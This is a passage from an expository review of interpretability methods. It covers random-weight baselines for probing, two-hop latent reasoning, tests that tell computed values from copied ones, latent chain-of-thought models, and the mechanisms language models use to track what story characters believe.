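Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to stop seeking a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help control it. Another is to adopt stricter criteria, and a third is to require several kinds of evidence. The first response is too weak to settle whether a model represents beliefs, because two equally useful explanations could disagree about the answer.

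### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made very many comparisons without correcting for their number. If 1,000 measurements have nothing to do with emotion, about 50 will pass by chance a test with a 5% threshold.

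*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. Its example runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the weak correlations, but it would not help when a result is far better than guessing but no better than an untrained network achieves, as with the nonlinear maps on Pythia.

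The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If *N* is the number of random copies and *k* is the number that score at least as high as the trained network, the standard formula for a p-value from such a comparison is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *N*).

Suppose an alignment scores 90% on the trained model, and 4 of 99 random copies reach 90% or more. Then *p* is 5/100, or 0.05. If none of the copies reaches 90%, *p* is 0.01. If the alignment scores 100% on the trained model and on every random copy, *p* is 1, and the perfect score is no evidence that the model has learned the variable. The researcher has to repeat the whole search on each copy, including the choice of layer and the training of the map. Otherwise the comparison is biased toward the trained model, because only its score comes from a full search.

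According to the paper, a test of this kind eliminates some false discoveries in probing and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. Besides comparing the model with one that has random weights, a researcher could randomise a single part of the network, or use a copy from early in training to check whether a result depends on what the model learned later.

The paper calls passing such a test a low bar. Both algorithms for "exclusive or" might fit the trained network better than any random algorithm, and the test would not distinguish between them. When a network has several routes that are each sufficient to produce the same answer, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. In the Sally story, an experimenter could change whether Sally saw the move, keep every place name the same, and check whether the proposed variable changes.

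## Telling a computed value from a copied one

In the Sally story, the right answer is a word from the text, so "basket" can reach a model's activations by copying. Researchers can avoid this with tasks whose intermediate value appears nowhere in the input. To complete "The capital of the country where the city of Lyon is located is", a model can go from Lyon to France and from France to Paris, although neither the question nor the answer mentions France. Similarly, if Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, a model can answer 47 without writing the subtotal, 60. However, the numbers that make up the subtotal are still in the text, and a probe that finds 60 may be adding them up itself.

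### Facts with an unstated link

Questions like the one about Lyon are called two-hop questions, and the unstated link is called the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They used Patchscopes, which needs no trained probe. It inserts an activation from one run into a second run, where the model is prompted to describe "x", and the experimenter checks whether the model writes "John Lennon".

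On questions that the models answered correctly, the bridge entity could be decoded from the activations at the last token of "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, it first appeared there around layer 8 on average, and the answer first appeared at the last token of the question around layer 17. One would expect this order if the model looks up Lennon and then his spouse.

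Models often fail such questions even when they know both facts. Biran and colleagues suggest that the second lookup starts too late, in layers that no longer hold the fact it needs. To test this, they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue. For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. They counted a question as fixed if any choice worked, so the figure is an upper limit. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests another explanation, that training gives the model one form of "John Lennon" for writing the name and another for looking up facts about him, so the result of the first lookup may be in the wrong form for the second.

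A right answer doesn't show that a model used the bridge entity, because "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appear together in training text. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could still answer with a part missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) kept only questions whose first entity and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. By a similar check, 85% of the questions in an earlier test allowed this shortcut. Success rates on the stricter test were about a third of those on a comparable test that allowed shortcuts.

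The remaining success rate depended heavily on the type of bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two facts. When GPT-4o knew both facts, it combined them correctly 84.5% of the time for countries but only 5.7% of the time for years, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. When it wrote out its reasoning, it succeeded 92.8% of the time overall. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes also recovered countries more often than years. These models date from 2024, so the success rates are probably out of date, but the gap between countries and years in both results is some evidence that real two-step recall is more common when the bridge entity is readable.

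Models can also take shortcuts in arithmetic. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which models treated subtraction as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. This worked on problems with a fixed layout, but accuracy collapsed when the steps came in random order.

Results on longer chains of facts also complicate the view that models look up one fact after another. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that on four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4, while the first bridge entity became readable at its own position only around layer 6. They found no such reversal on two-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. Some of the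 early answers may also be shortcuts, since requiring a model to know each fact doesn't rule out a direct association between the first entity and the last. Either way, the order in which values become readable is weak evidence about the order in which the model computes them.

### A digit that an ordinary probe misses

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested whether models work out an answer before they write a chain of thought, the visible reasoning that leads up to it. They used problems such as "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position, and counted a value as computed once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain was 50.5% accurate for the sub-answer *b* and 17.9% for the answer *a*. Accuracy for both passed 90% only while the model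 was writing the chain. Replacing activations in the chain changed the final answer, while replacing those in the question had little effect. They concluded that models compute sub-answers only as they write them.

The probing half of this argument treats a probe's failure as a sign that the value is absent. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested that assumption on a single digit that certainly came from the question. The test uses minimal pairs, prompts that differ in only one token. Shalev Merin made 137 families of ten prompts from 77 word problems. The prompts in each family differ only in the last digit of one number. For example, Maya might start with anywhere from 30 to 39 stickers. Any difference between the ten activations at the last prompt token, where the answer begins, must come from that digit.

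If *h*ᵢ is the activation for the *i*th prompt in a family, the minimal-pair probe receives

*h*ᵢ − (*h*₀ + *h*₁ + … + *h*₉) / 10.

The subtraction removes everything the ten prompts share, such as the names and the type of problem. On new questions, this probe identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and 92% to 97% of the time in Ouro-1.4B. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, scored between 12% and 27%.

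More training data didn't close the gap. With about 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 52% at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and at most 29% at that model's other layers. The digit is hard to read because it changes the activations much less than a change of question does. When prompts differ only in their numbers, as in "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe reads both numbers almost perfectly. The minimal-pair probe has an easier task because it relies on other versions of the same question. It can show that the digit is present, but it can't read the digit from a new prompt.

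So an ordinary probe's failure at the last prompt token is only weak evidence that a value is absent, and success there is weak evidence that the model computed it. When Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with "43 red benches", the minimal-pair probe could read both the last digit of the number and the colour at the last prompt token, with at least 96% accuracy. Every token the study varied left such a trace. A probe that seems to find Maya's subtotal might therefore be deriving it from traces of the two numbers she started with.

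### Four tests for a computed value

Shalev Merin proposes tests to separate these cases, using families of problems in which two numbers, *a* and *b*, vary together while everything else stays fixed. The candidate computed value is a function of both numbers, such as the last digit of *a* + *b*.

The copy test checks whether a probe does better than copies of the inputs would allow. Suppose the activations hold only *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*), a separate trace of each number. A linear probe's score for any candidate value is then the sum of a term that depends on *a* and a term that depends on *b*, so the probe can do no better than one given a plain list of the digits. The accuracy of the probe given the digits is the "copy ceiling". The test is conditional probing with the inputs as the baseline. The number of benches in the park fails it because a copy accounts for everything a probe can read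 about that number.

Beating the copy ceiling shows only that the model has combined the numbers in some way. When the looped model Ouro was asked "What is A plus B?", a probe for *a* + *b* just before the answer beat its copy ceiling by 37 percentage points, but a probe for *a* − *b* beat its own by 46, although the question requires no subtraction. The operation test rejects such mixtures by using twin problems that differ only in whether a friend "gave her" or "took" some stickers, and checking whether the activations favour the sum in the first version and the difference in the second.

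To measure this, the test removes the copies of the inputs from the activations and calculates what share of the remaining variation each candidate explains. Let *V*₊ be this share on addition problems and *V*₋ the share on subtraction problems. Then

*D*₊ = *V*₊(*a* + *b*) − *V*₊(*a* − *b*),
*D*₋ = *V*₋(*a* − *b*) − *V*₋(*a* + *b*),
*I* = (*D*₊ + *D*₋) / 2.

A bias in a model's activations towards differences, whatever the question, raises *D*₋ and lowers *D*₊ by the same amount, so it cancels out of *I*. A candidate passes only if *D*₊ and *D*₋ are both positive and *I* is at least 30% of *N*, the average share that the needed value explains.

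The 30% threshold is the mixing test. Shalev Merin built 420 artificial sets of activations that contained copies of the inputs and a random mixture of them, but no sum or difference as such. The highest ratio of *I* to *N* among these sets was 0.19, and the threshold is 1.5 times that ratio, rounded up. Without such a threshold, random mixtures can look like computed values. In an earlier version of the operation test, which used probe accuracy, they scored up to 0.14, close to the 0.157 that Ouro scored on word problems.

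The use test is an interchange intervention on the subspace that distinguishes the candidate's values, with any directions that also carry the copied digits removed first. In a short version of the problems from Kudo and colleagues, swapping the subspace for *b* changed the *b* that Qwen2.5-7B wrote in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% once those directions were removed. Most of the sub-answer's apparent effect therefore came from a copied input.

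### Trying the tests where the answer is known

The original operation test, which compared how accurately probes could read the sum and the difference of two numbers, failed its own check. It didn't detect *b* just before Qwen2.5-7B writes "5" in "b = 5, a = 6", when the model must have *b* in some form. At that point the activations identified the two numbers so clearly that probes could read any function of them, including random ones, with at least 99% accuracy, so the sum couldn't score meaningfully higher than the difference.

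Shalev Merin replaced accuracy with shares of variation and fixed the new rules before trying them on new cases. The revised test detected *a* in Qwen2.5-7B and *b* in Mistral-7B just before the models wrote them, and gave no false alarms on 420 new artificial data sets. The Mistral control replaced a planned one whose model made too many mistakes. The revised test's result was unclear three tokens before the models wrote *b*, so an unclear result further from the written value doesn't show that the value is absent.

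To study a value that a model uses but never writes, Shalev Merin returned to two-hop questions. Qwen2.5-7B completed "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" for 1,038 cities in 25 countries. The table compares two positions in the prompt. Its last four columns show how often the model named the capital of the other city's country after a swap at layers 8, 12 and 16.

| Position | Country readable from layer 12 | Whole state | Country's directions | Directions copied from the city's name | Random directions |
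|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the city's name | 94–96% | 85% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Last token of the prompt | 92–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is one of the clearest examples of a value that is present at two positions but used at only one. A probe would score about equally well at both, but only a change at the city's name affects the answer. At the end of the prompt, even replacing the whole state had no effect through layer 20, so choosing better directions could not have helped.

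The result leaves some doubt about whether the model uses the country or its capital. Each country in the experiment has one capital, so directions that separate the countries also separate the capitals. The question mentions "capital" before the city, so the model could in principle have found the capital by the time it finished reading the city's name. Running the same swap on a question about the country's currency would help to rule this out.

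The last check used small transformers trained for the purpose. Their input was two numbers with a plus or minus sign, then a semicolon, six filler tokens and a third number. The models had to add or subtract the first two numbers, look the result up in a fixed table and add the third number, with all arithmetic modulo 23. DAS had already found the result of the first step at the semicolon. The use test detected it there in all five models and gave no false positives in control models whose task didn't require that step. The operation test also detected it at the semicolon, but gave a positive result at the filler tokens too. A separate probe confirmed that the value was present at the fillers, although the models didn't use it there. A positive operation test is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only the use test shows whether the model relies on it.

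The use test can also miss a value that a model uses. In some versions of this experiment, removing the copy's directions also removed more than half of the value's directions. The test then detected the value in only three of the five models, and in none of them when the signal was faint.

### A subtotal in a looped model

Ouro-1.4B is a looped model, which passes its activations through the same layers up to four times before producing each token. The extra passes might work as a hidden chain of thought. When Ouro answers school maths problems without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy rises from 6.5% after one pass to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain comes from the second pass, which also helps on tasks without arithmetic, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model computes intermediate values.

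Shalev Merin tested Ouro on problems like Maya's, where the answer is *a* + *b* − *c*, and looked at the point where it has the "4" of 47 and is about to write the "7". On addition problems, the sum explained 0.006 of the remaining variation and the difference 0.004. On subtraction problems, the sum explained 0.001 and the difference 0.008. From these rounded figures,

*I* = (0.002 + 0.007) / 2 = 0.0045,
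*N* = (0.006 + 0.008) / 2 = 0.007,

and the ratio is about 0.64 (0.63 before rounding), well above the threshold of 0.30. The result also held after a correction for carrying and borrowing.

This signal is real but very small. Ouro may have computed 60 and then subtracted 13. Or it may have reached 47 in some other way, and the 60 is detectable because the activations combine the answer with a copy of the 13. No probe can distinguish these two cases, because *a* + *b* always equals the answer plus *c*.

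It is also unclear whether Ouro uses the subtotal. Swapping the directions for the subtotal, *a* + *b*, during the first three passes changed the digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. But swapping the directions for *a* − *b*, which these problems don't need, worked slightly more often than swapping those for *a* + *b*.

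The operation test found no clear sign of a running total in Ouro at the end of the sentence "Her friend gives her 30 more stickers," where one might expect to find it if the model kept one. Replacing the whole state at every token after the number in that sentence changed the answer in only 0.1% of pairs, while replacing the number's own token changed it in 91%. Ouro seems to use the number directly when it answers, whether or not it also keeps a running total.

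### Does the sub-answer come before the chain?

Shalev Merin also retested Kudo and colleagues' claim on Qwen2.5-7B. Before the chain of thought, an ordinary probe read the sub-answer *b* with 64% accuracy, somewhat higher than in the original study. The activations combined the two numbers in *b*'s equation beyond the copy ceiling, but the result of the operation test was unclear. The chain starts by restating the equations, so the model can compute *b* from its own text. In a small check of 40 pairs, replacing activations at the end of *b*'s equation or at the end of the prompt never changed the *b* that the model wrote. This suggests that the chain doesn't use an earlier sub-answer from those positions, but it doesn't rule one out.

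When Qwen2.5-7B has to answer immediately, it can't rely on a written sub-answer, yet it still gets 69% of the problems right. Shalev Merin tested whether it carries *b* forward to the answer, using pairs such as these:

- a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, so *b* is 4 and *a* is 6
- a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, so *b* is 5 and *a* is 6

Five tokens lie between the equation for *b* and the token just before the answer. If the model's states at these tokens carry *b*, replacing all of them in the first problem with those from the second should give 2 + 5 = 7, which is the answer to neither problem. The test replaces the whole state at every layer, so it doesn't depend on finding the directions that encode *b*.

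These pairs can't reveal a finished answer, because the answer is 6 in both problems. A second set of pairs therefore used problems with different answers, to measure how often the model gave the other problem's answer. In each table cell, the first figure is for pairs that differ in the first number of *b*'s equation, and the second is for pairs that differ in the second number.

| Tokens replaced at every layer | Same answers: predicted new answer | Different answers: other problem's answer |
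|---|---|---|
| The number that differs in *b*'s equation | 90% / 88% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| The five tokens after *b*'s equation | 0.3% / 0.2% | 8.1% / 8.3% |
| Only the last of the five, "=" | at most 2%, in a smaller pilot | 5.8% / 5.4% |

The model almost never carries *b* by itself through these five tokens. This supports Kudo and colleagues' claim about the sub-answer, but only for one model and for problems it answers correctly. The 8% in the other pairs is clearly above zero but below the 10% Shalev Merin had set as the threshold for a positive result. It could come from a finished answer, from *b* together with the other number, or from copies of the inputs. Most of it comes from the "=" in the line the model is completing, which is arguably part of the output rather than the question.

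The numbers in *b*'s equation affect the answer until about layer 23 of 28, so Qwen2.5-7B seems to put the answer together very late. It might compute *b* in those last layers, or it might have memorised the answers to such small sums and never compute *b*. At the last prompt token, an ordinary probe still reads *b* with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value, even though the answer doesn't depend on the activations there.

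### Models trained to reason without words

Some newer models are designed to reason in hidden steps. They feed their final activations back in as the next input instead of writing a word, and repeat this several times before answering. Several studies from 2026 test these steps with interventions as well as readouts. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each hidden step as a variable in a causal model and changes it to find out whether the answer depends on it. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares the hidden steps with written ones before intervening on them.

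Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a method that trains a model to answer after six hidden steps by matching its activations to those it has after writing out its reasoning. They applied it to a small transformer and a task with known intermediate values. Each value is the previous one times the next input, plus 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

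*s*₁ = *x*₁, *s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ × *x*ₜ + 1 (mod 50).

For the inputs 3, 4 and 6, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 6 + 1 = 79, and the answer is 29, the remainder when 79 is divided by 50.

With three inputs, the intermediate value was readable at all six hidden steps. To see which steps mattered, Liang and Pan gave the model a wrong second input and restored activations from a correct run. Restoring them at the marker that opens the hidden steps could bring accuracy back to 100%. Restoring them at the first two steps recovered roughly 80% and 70%, and restoring them at later steps had no effect. The last input instead went almost directly to the answer position.

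The third and fourth hidden steps each hold a usable copy of the value, even though restoring either one alone changed nothing. In a further experiment, the answer position could draw on only one hidden step, and any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The model probably reads several copies at once, so one correct copy can't outweigh wrong ones elsewhere. The lack of effect from restoring a single step may therefore not mean that the value there is unused. Replacing all the relevant positions together, as Shalev Merin did for the five tokens, avoids this problem.

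With four inputs, the model still formed both intermediate values, but with five or more, usually only the last one or two were readable, so the hidden steps didn't reproduce the full calculation. Liang and Pan explain this by how much the task lets a model forget about earlier inputs. Modulo 50, for example, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, and after that it no longer matters which came before. Modulo a prime number, multiplying by anything except 0 keeps different values different, so the answer still depends on every earlier input. When the task used a prime modulus, the model's accuracy fell and the intermediate values became hard to read or disappeared.

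## How models keep track of what characters believe

To work out what a character believes, a model has to combine facts from different parts of a story, such as who moved an object and who was watching. Probes can often decode the result, but they don't show how the model computes it. Three groups have used interventions to trace the steps. They studied different models and use different terms, which makes it harder to tell how far their accounts agree.

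### Bob, Carla and two drinks

Prakash and colleagues wrote stories in which two people each fill a container. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the rules in the prompt, characters have beliefs only about actions that they carried out or could observe, and the answer is otherwise "unknown". Bob therefore believes that the bottle contains beer, but the right answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown". If the story also includes a statement that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer for the cup becomes "coffee".

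Nobody changes a drink after pouring it, so none of the beliefs in these stories is false. The stories test whether a model keeps track of who knows what, which is only part of what the Sally story requires. They are useful because experimenters can change each name, container and drink without making the story incoherent.

The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered about 95% of the questions correctly without the sentences about who can see whom, and 92% with them. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct also scored above 80% in both conditions. Many other models didn't, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 72% without the sentences and 31% with them.

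According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives each important word an ordering ID, a label that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee are the second. The label occupies a small subspace of the activations and doesn't depend on the word, so any other name in Bob's place would get the same one.

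The model then uses these labels in a process they call a lookback, which works much like a cloakroom ticket. One half of the ticket stays with the coat and the owner keeps the other, so that the attendant can later find the coat by matching the two halves. In a lookback, the half that stays is the *address*, the half that travels to a later token is the *pointer*, and the coat is the *payload*. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the steps are:

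1. While reading the story, the model stores the address "second character, second object" at the word "coffee". The payload beside it is "second drink".
2. While reading the question, it builds the pointer "second character, second object" from "Carla" and "cup" and moves it to the last token.
3. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and an attention head brings "second drink" to the last token. This is the *binding lookback*.
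4. "Second drink" now serves as a new pointer. It matches the same label at "coffee", and a head brings back the word itself. This is the *answer lookback*.

Attention heads can do this matching because of how they choose where to look. A head computes a query *q* from the current token and a key *k* from each earlier one, and its attention to an earlier token is proportional to

exp(*q* · *k* / √*d*),

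where *d* is the length of the two vectors. Suppose the pointer produces the query (0, 4), while the addresses at "beer" and "coffee" produce the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The products are 0 and 4. Leaving out the division by √*d*, the head puts *e*⁴ / (1 + *e*⁴), or 98%, of its attention on "coffee".

The question comes after the story, so labelling the word and finding it later takes less computation than preparing an answer to every possible question.

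### The answer that neither run gave

The best evidence for this account comes from swapping the model's state at the last token, just before it answers. In both runs, the question is about Carla's cup. In the base run, the answer is "coffee". In the source run, Carla now comes first and fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink, so the answer is "tea".

If the last token already holds the answer, copying its state from the source run should make the model output "tea". If it holds only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and output "beer", which is not the answer in either run.

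When Prakash and colleagues swapped the state at any layer from 34 to 52, Llama-3-70B consistently answered "beer", but when they swapped it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The answer lookback seems to take place between layers 52 and 56, where the state stops carrying the label and starts carrying the word.

This is very strong evidence that the last token holds a reference to a position in the story before it holds the drink itself. Copying a drink from the source story could not produce "beer", because that story contains no beer. Replacing the whole state also gave this result, so it doesn't depend on a learned direction that might have activated a dormant pathway. Swapping only a small learned subspace had the same effect.

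The swap alone doesn't show which label the last token holds. In the source story, Carla is the first character, the cup is the first object and tea is the first drink. Copying "first character, first object" into the base run would also lead the model to "beer". Other experiments help separate the labels by changing them at earlier words.

In one experiment, the source story has the same two sentences in the opposite order. Prakash and colleagues replaced the state at "beer" with the state at "beer" from the run on the source story, and did the same for "coffee". This kept each word the same but gave it the other word's labels. The answer changed to the other drink, most reliably at layers 33 to 38, which suggests that the model matches characters and objects at about that depth. For most of layers 34 to 52, then, the last token probably holds the number of the drink.

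Another experiment swapped the labels at the characters and containers. According to the lookback account, the pointer and the address both come from these labels, so the swap should change both copies without changing the answer. But if the experimenter keeps the states at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changes, and the model should name the wrong drink. Both predictions held, and the change in answer appeared at layers 20 to 34. It is hard to think of a simple shortcut that would produce this pattern.

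Other work also suggests that position in the text affects how models look up facts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) proposes that when a model is told what Alice and Bob eat and is then asked about Bob, it uses the order of mention to find the right fact and then reads it. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes an additional mechanism, in which a pointer starts at the answer word, passes to the word bound to it and reaches the last token through the question. Models therefore probably don't rely on ordering IDs alone to look up facts.

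### When Bob can see Carla

Unlike Carla's belief about the cup, Bob's is one the model has to infer from two separate statements in the story, that Carla poured the coffee and that Bob can observe her. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model does this with a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. On their account, the model creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there as an address and sends another to the question as a pointer. The payload contains information about whose actions Bob knows about.

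Researchers copied states from a run where one character can observe the other into a run where the character can't, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying the states at the sentence about who can observe whom changed the answer from layer 10 to layer 23. Copying the states at the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets of states were copied together.

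Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the pointer and the address, since each swap alone changes only one of them. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the information moves to the question gradually over several layers and each swap captures only part of it. The combined swap doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it replaces nearly everything after the two pouring sentences.

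What the payload represents is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues think it is probably the ordering ID of the observed character. They tested this by stopping the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, which made the swaps less successful. But with only two characters, "Carla" and "the other person" refer to the same character, and they say they can't determine exactly what the payload means from their stories. The inference from seeing to believing, which is central to the Sally story, is therefore the least certain part of the account.

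The basic pattern did appear in other models and stories. Swapping whole states gave similar results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. In stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, Qwen used the same two lookbacks when no character could see another. None of the three models reliably answered the three-character questions that involved visibility, which ruled out studying the third lookback in those stories.

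Prakash and colleagues also tried BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor and the milk. These stories do contain false beliefs. In one example, they copied the last token's state from an unrelated story, whose answer was "thrilling plot", into the model's run on the milk story. Copying it at layers 33 to 51 changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", and copying it after layer 59 changed the answer to "thrilling plot".

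They call the BigToM results preliminary because they couldn't repeat every experiment on those stories. The subspaces that held the labels also differed considerably from those in the restaurant stories. A researcher who had located the pointer in one set of stories would have to locate it again in another, so the representation falls well short of uniformity in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense.

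### A slot for the drink and a router for the question

Steele and colleagues ask how a model keeps a character's belief separate from reality. They use sentences about the colours of objects, but the restaurant example can show the same distinction. Suppose a text says that the bottle contains water but Bob believes it contains beer. A model should complete "Bob thinks the bottle contains" with "beer" and "In fact the bottle contains" with "water".

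Here the text states Bob's belief, which Steele and colleagues call an *asserted* belief. A *derived* belief is one the model has to infer. For example, if Carla fills the bottle with beer, Dan refills it with water, and Bob sees only Carla, the model has to infer that Bob thinks the bottle contains beer. When Steele and colleagues changed which of two people the observer saw, the model's answer about a derived belief changed in at least 98.5% of cases. When they added a sentence about visibility to a text that stated the belief, the answer stayed the same in 95% to 100% of cases.

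They then used DAS to find one subspace that controls answers about asserted beliefs and another that controls answers about derived beliefs. To measure how far the two overlap, they applied each subspace to the other kind of question and calculated roughly

transfer = (effect on the other question − random effect) / (effect on its own question − random effect).

A transfer value of 0 means the subspace does no better on the other question than a random subspace, and 1 means it works as well on the other question as on its own. In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 0.89 from derived to asserted beliefs but only 0.47 from asserted to derived.

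Steele and colleagues conclude that both kinds of belief fill the same "value slot". They then tested whether the slot marks its contents as a belief. If it did, a subspace trained on questions about belief should fail on questions about reality. The subspace worked almost as well on questions about reality, with 89% to 95% of its usual effect in their summary, though one direction in OLMo-2-7B reached only 85%. The slot seems to hold "beer" or "water" without recording whether this is what Bob thinks or what is in the bottle.

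This result is less surprising than it may sound, because the slot is at the token for the value. A subspace that only copied the input, by encoding which drink the word names, would also work for both beliefs and reality.

Word order makes this reading more likely for derived beliefs. In Steele and colleagues' example, the sentence about who saw whom comes after both colours, so the model's state at the first colour can't reflect whether the observer saw that colour being applied. The model has to work out the belief at a later token. But their general description of the method places the swap at the moment of answering, when a derived value could already be present, so it matters exactly where each experiment intervened.

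A probe on the same tokens could also classify with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. The tokens therefore carry this information, but not in the subspace that controls the answer. Someone using only the probe would have concluded that the model separates belief from reality at that point.

The separation instead appears at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a "router". To find it, they took a component of the last token's state from a separate text about a different object with a different value. In our example, this text might say that Carla believes the jar contains juice. They put this component into a question that the model would normally answer with the bottle's real contents.

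The model should now answer "juice" if the component encoded a drink, and "beer" if it encoded an instruction to report the belief. In the colour version, the answer always changed to the colour that the character believed was correct, not the colour from the other text. A component taken from a text about reality had the opposite effect on questions about belief.

There seem to be two separate routers rather than a single two-way switch. Applying either router to the other's task had at most 28% of the normal effect, and their subspaces were nearly at right angles. This also makes it less likely that the component just means "give the other answer", since a single signal of that kind should work in both directions.

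Models may use the same parts to track beliefs about beliefs as they use to track simple beliefs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on questions about what Ben thinks kept 90% of its effect on questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, the nested question had a separate router. Steele and colleagues treat both findings as preliminary because each comes from one model.

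### How well the controls work

Steele and colleagues took care to exclude two shortcuts. A model might name whatever came last (recency bias), so they randomised the order of the clauses and compared accuracy between the orders. It might also copy the only colour mentioned, so they included two colours in the stories about derived and false beliefs. Base models often needed a few worked examples before they could answer questions about both belief and reality. These examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, so a model couldn't succeed by copying from the matching type of clause.

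Steele and colleagues also took several precautions against a subspace that DAS had merely fitted to the right answers:

- They allowed only linear subspaces, which excludes the nonlinear maps that can fit any algorithm to any network.
- They measured every effect against that of random subspaces and tested on items they hadn't used for training.
- They looked for results that a merely fitted subspace would have little reason to produce, such as the transfer between asserted and derived beliefs and the separation of the two routers.
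- They deleted the routers during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief router lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and deleting the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Deleting the wrong router or a random subspace made little difference.
- They checked that a router trained on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

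The deletion test is the most impressive of these, but it doesn't fully rule out a dormant pathway. In the three-unit network from Makelov and colleagues, the misleading direction lies halfway between the first two units. Deleting it from the state (3, 0, 3) gives (1.5, −1.5, 3), and the output falls from 3 to 0, although neither of the first two units affects the output in an ordinary run. Steele and colleagues worked in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, which helps. Repeating the whole search on a model with random weights would be a useful further check.

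One of their controls failed in the Qwen models. Adding the belief component to a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. They attribute this to slightly unnatural activations in the texts that supplied the component. The results for Qwen2.5-7B also depended on the sample of items. The model answered both kinds of question well enough to meet their standard in only one of five samples, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in all five.

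### Heads for belief and heads for reality

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about language models and runs experiments to test them. One case study looked for attention heads that handle beliefs. A typical prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, then asks either where James thinks it is held or where it is really held. The right answer to the second question, New Jersey, doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to recall it from training.

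Wang and colleagues call these questions "attributed belief" and "personal belief". The second name is misleading because that question is about reality, and a model could recall the right place without having a belief in any stronger sense. "Belief question" and "reality question" are clearer names.

To find candidate heads, the system measured how strongly each parameter affects the log-probability *s* of the right answer. The score of parameter θ is the average of

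(∂*s* / ∂θ)²

over many prompts. The system combined these scores for each head, left out heads that matter for recalling facts in general, and then tested the rest by setting their outputs to zero. A model counted as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the other one, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on belief questions | Accuracy on reality questions |
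|---|---|---|
| One head in layer 4 | fell from 86% to 34% | 71% afterwards |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | rose to 100% | fell from 78% to 21% |

Random heads had little effect, and the model's predictions on ordinary text became only slightly worse. The system also tracked the heads during training. Pythia-1B was already good at belief questions after 2,000 training steps, while its accuracy on reality questions improved slowly until training ended at 143,000 steps. The effect of switching off each group of heads grew as the ability it supports improved.

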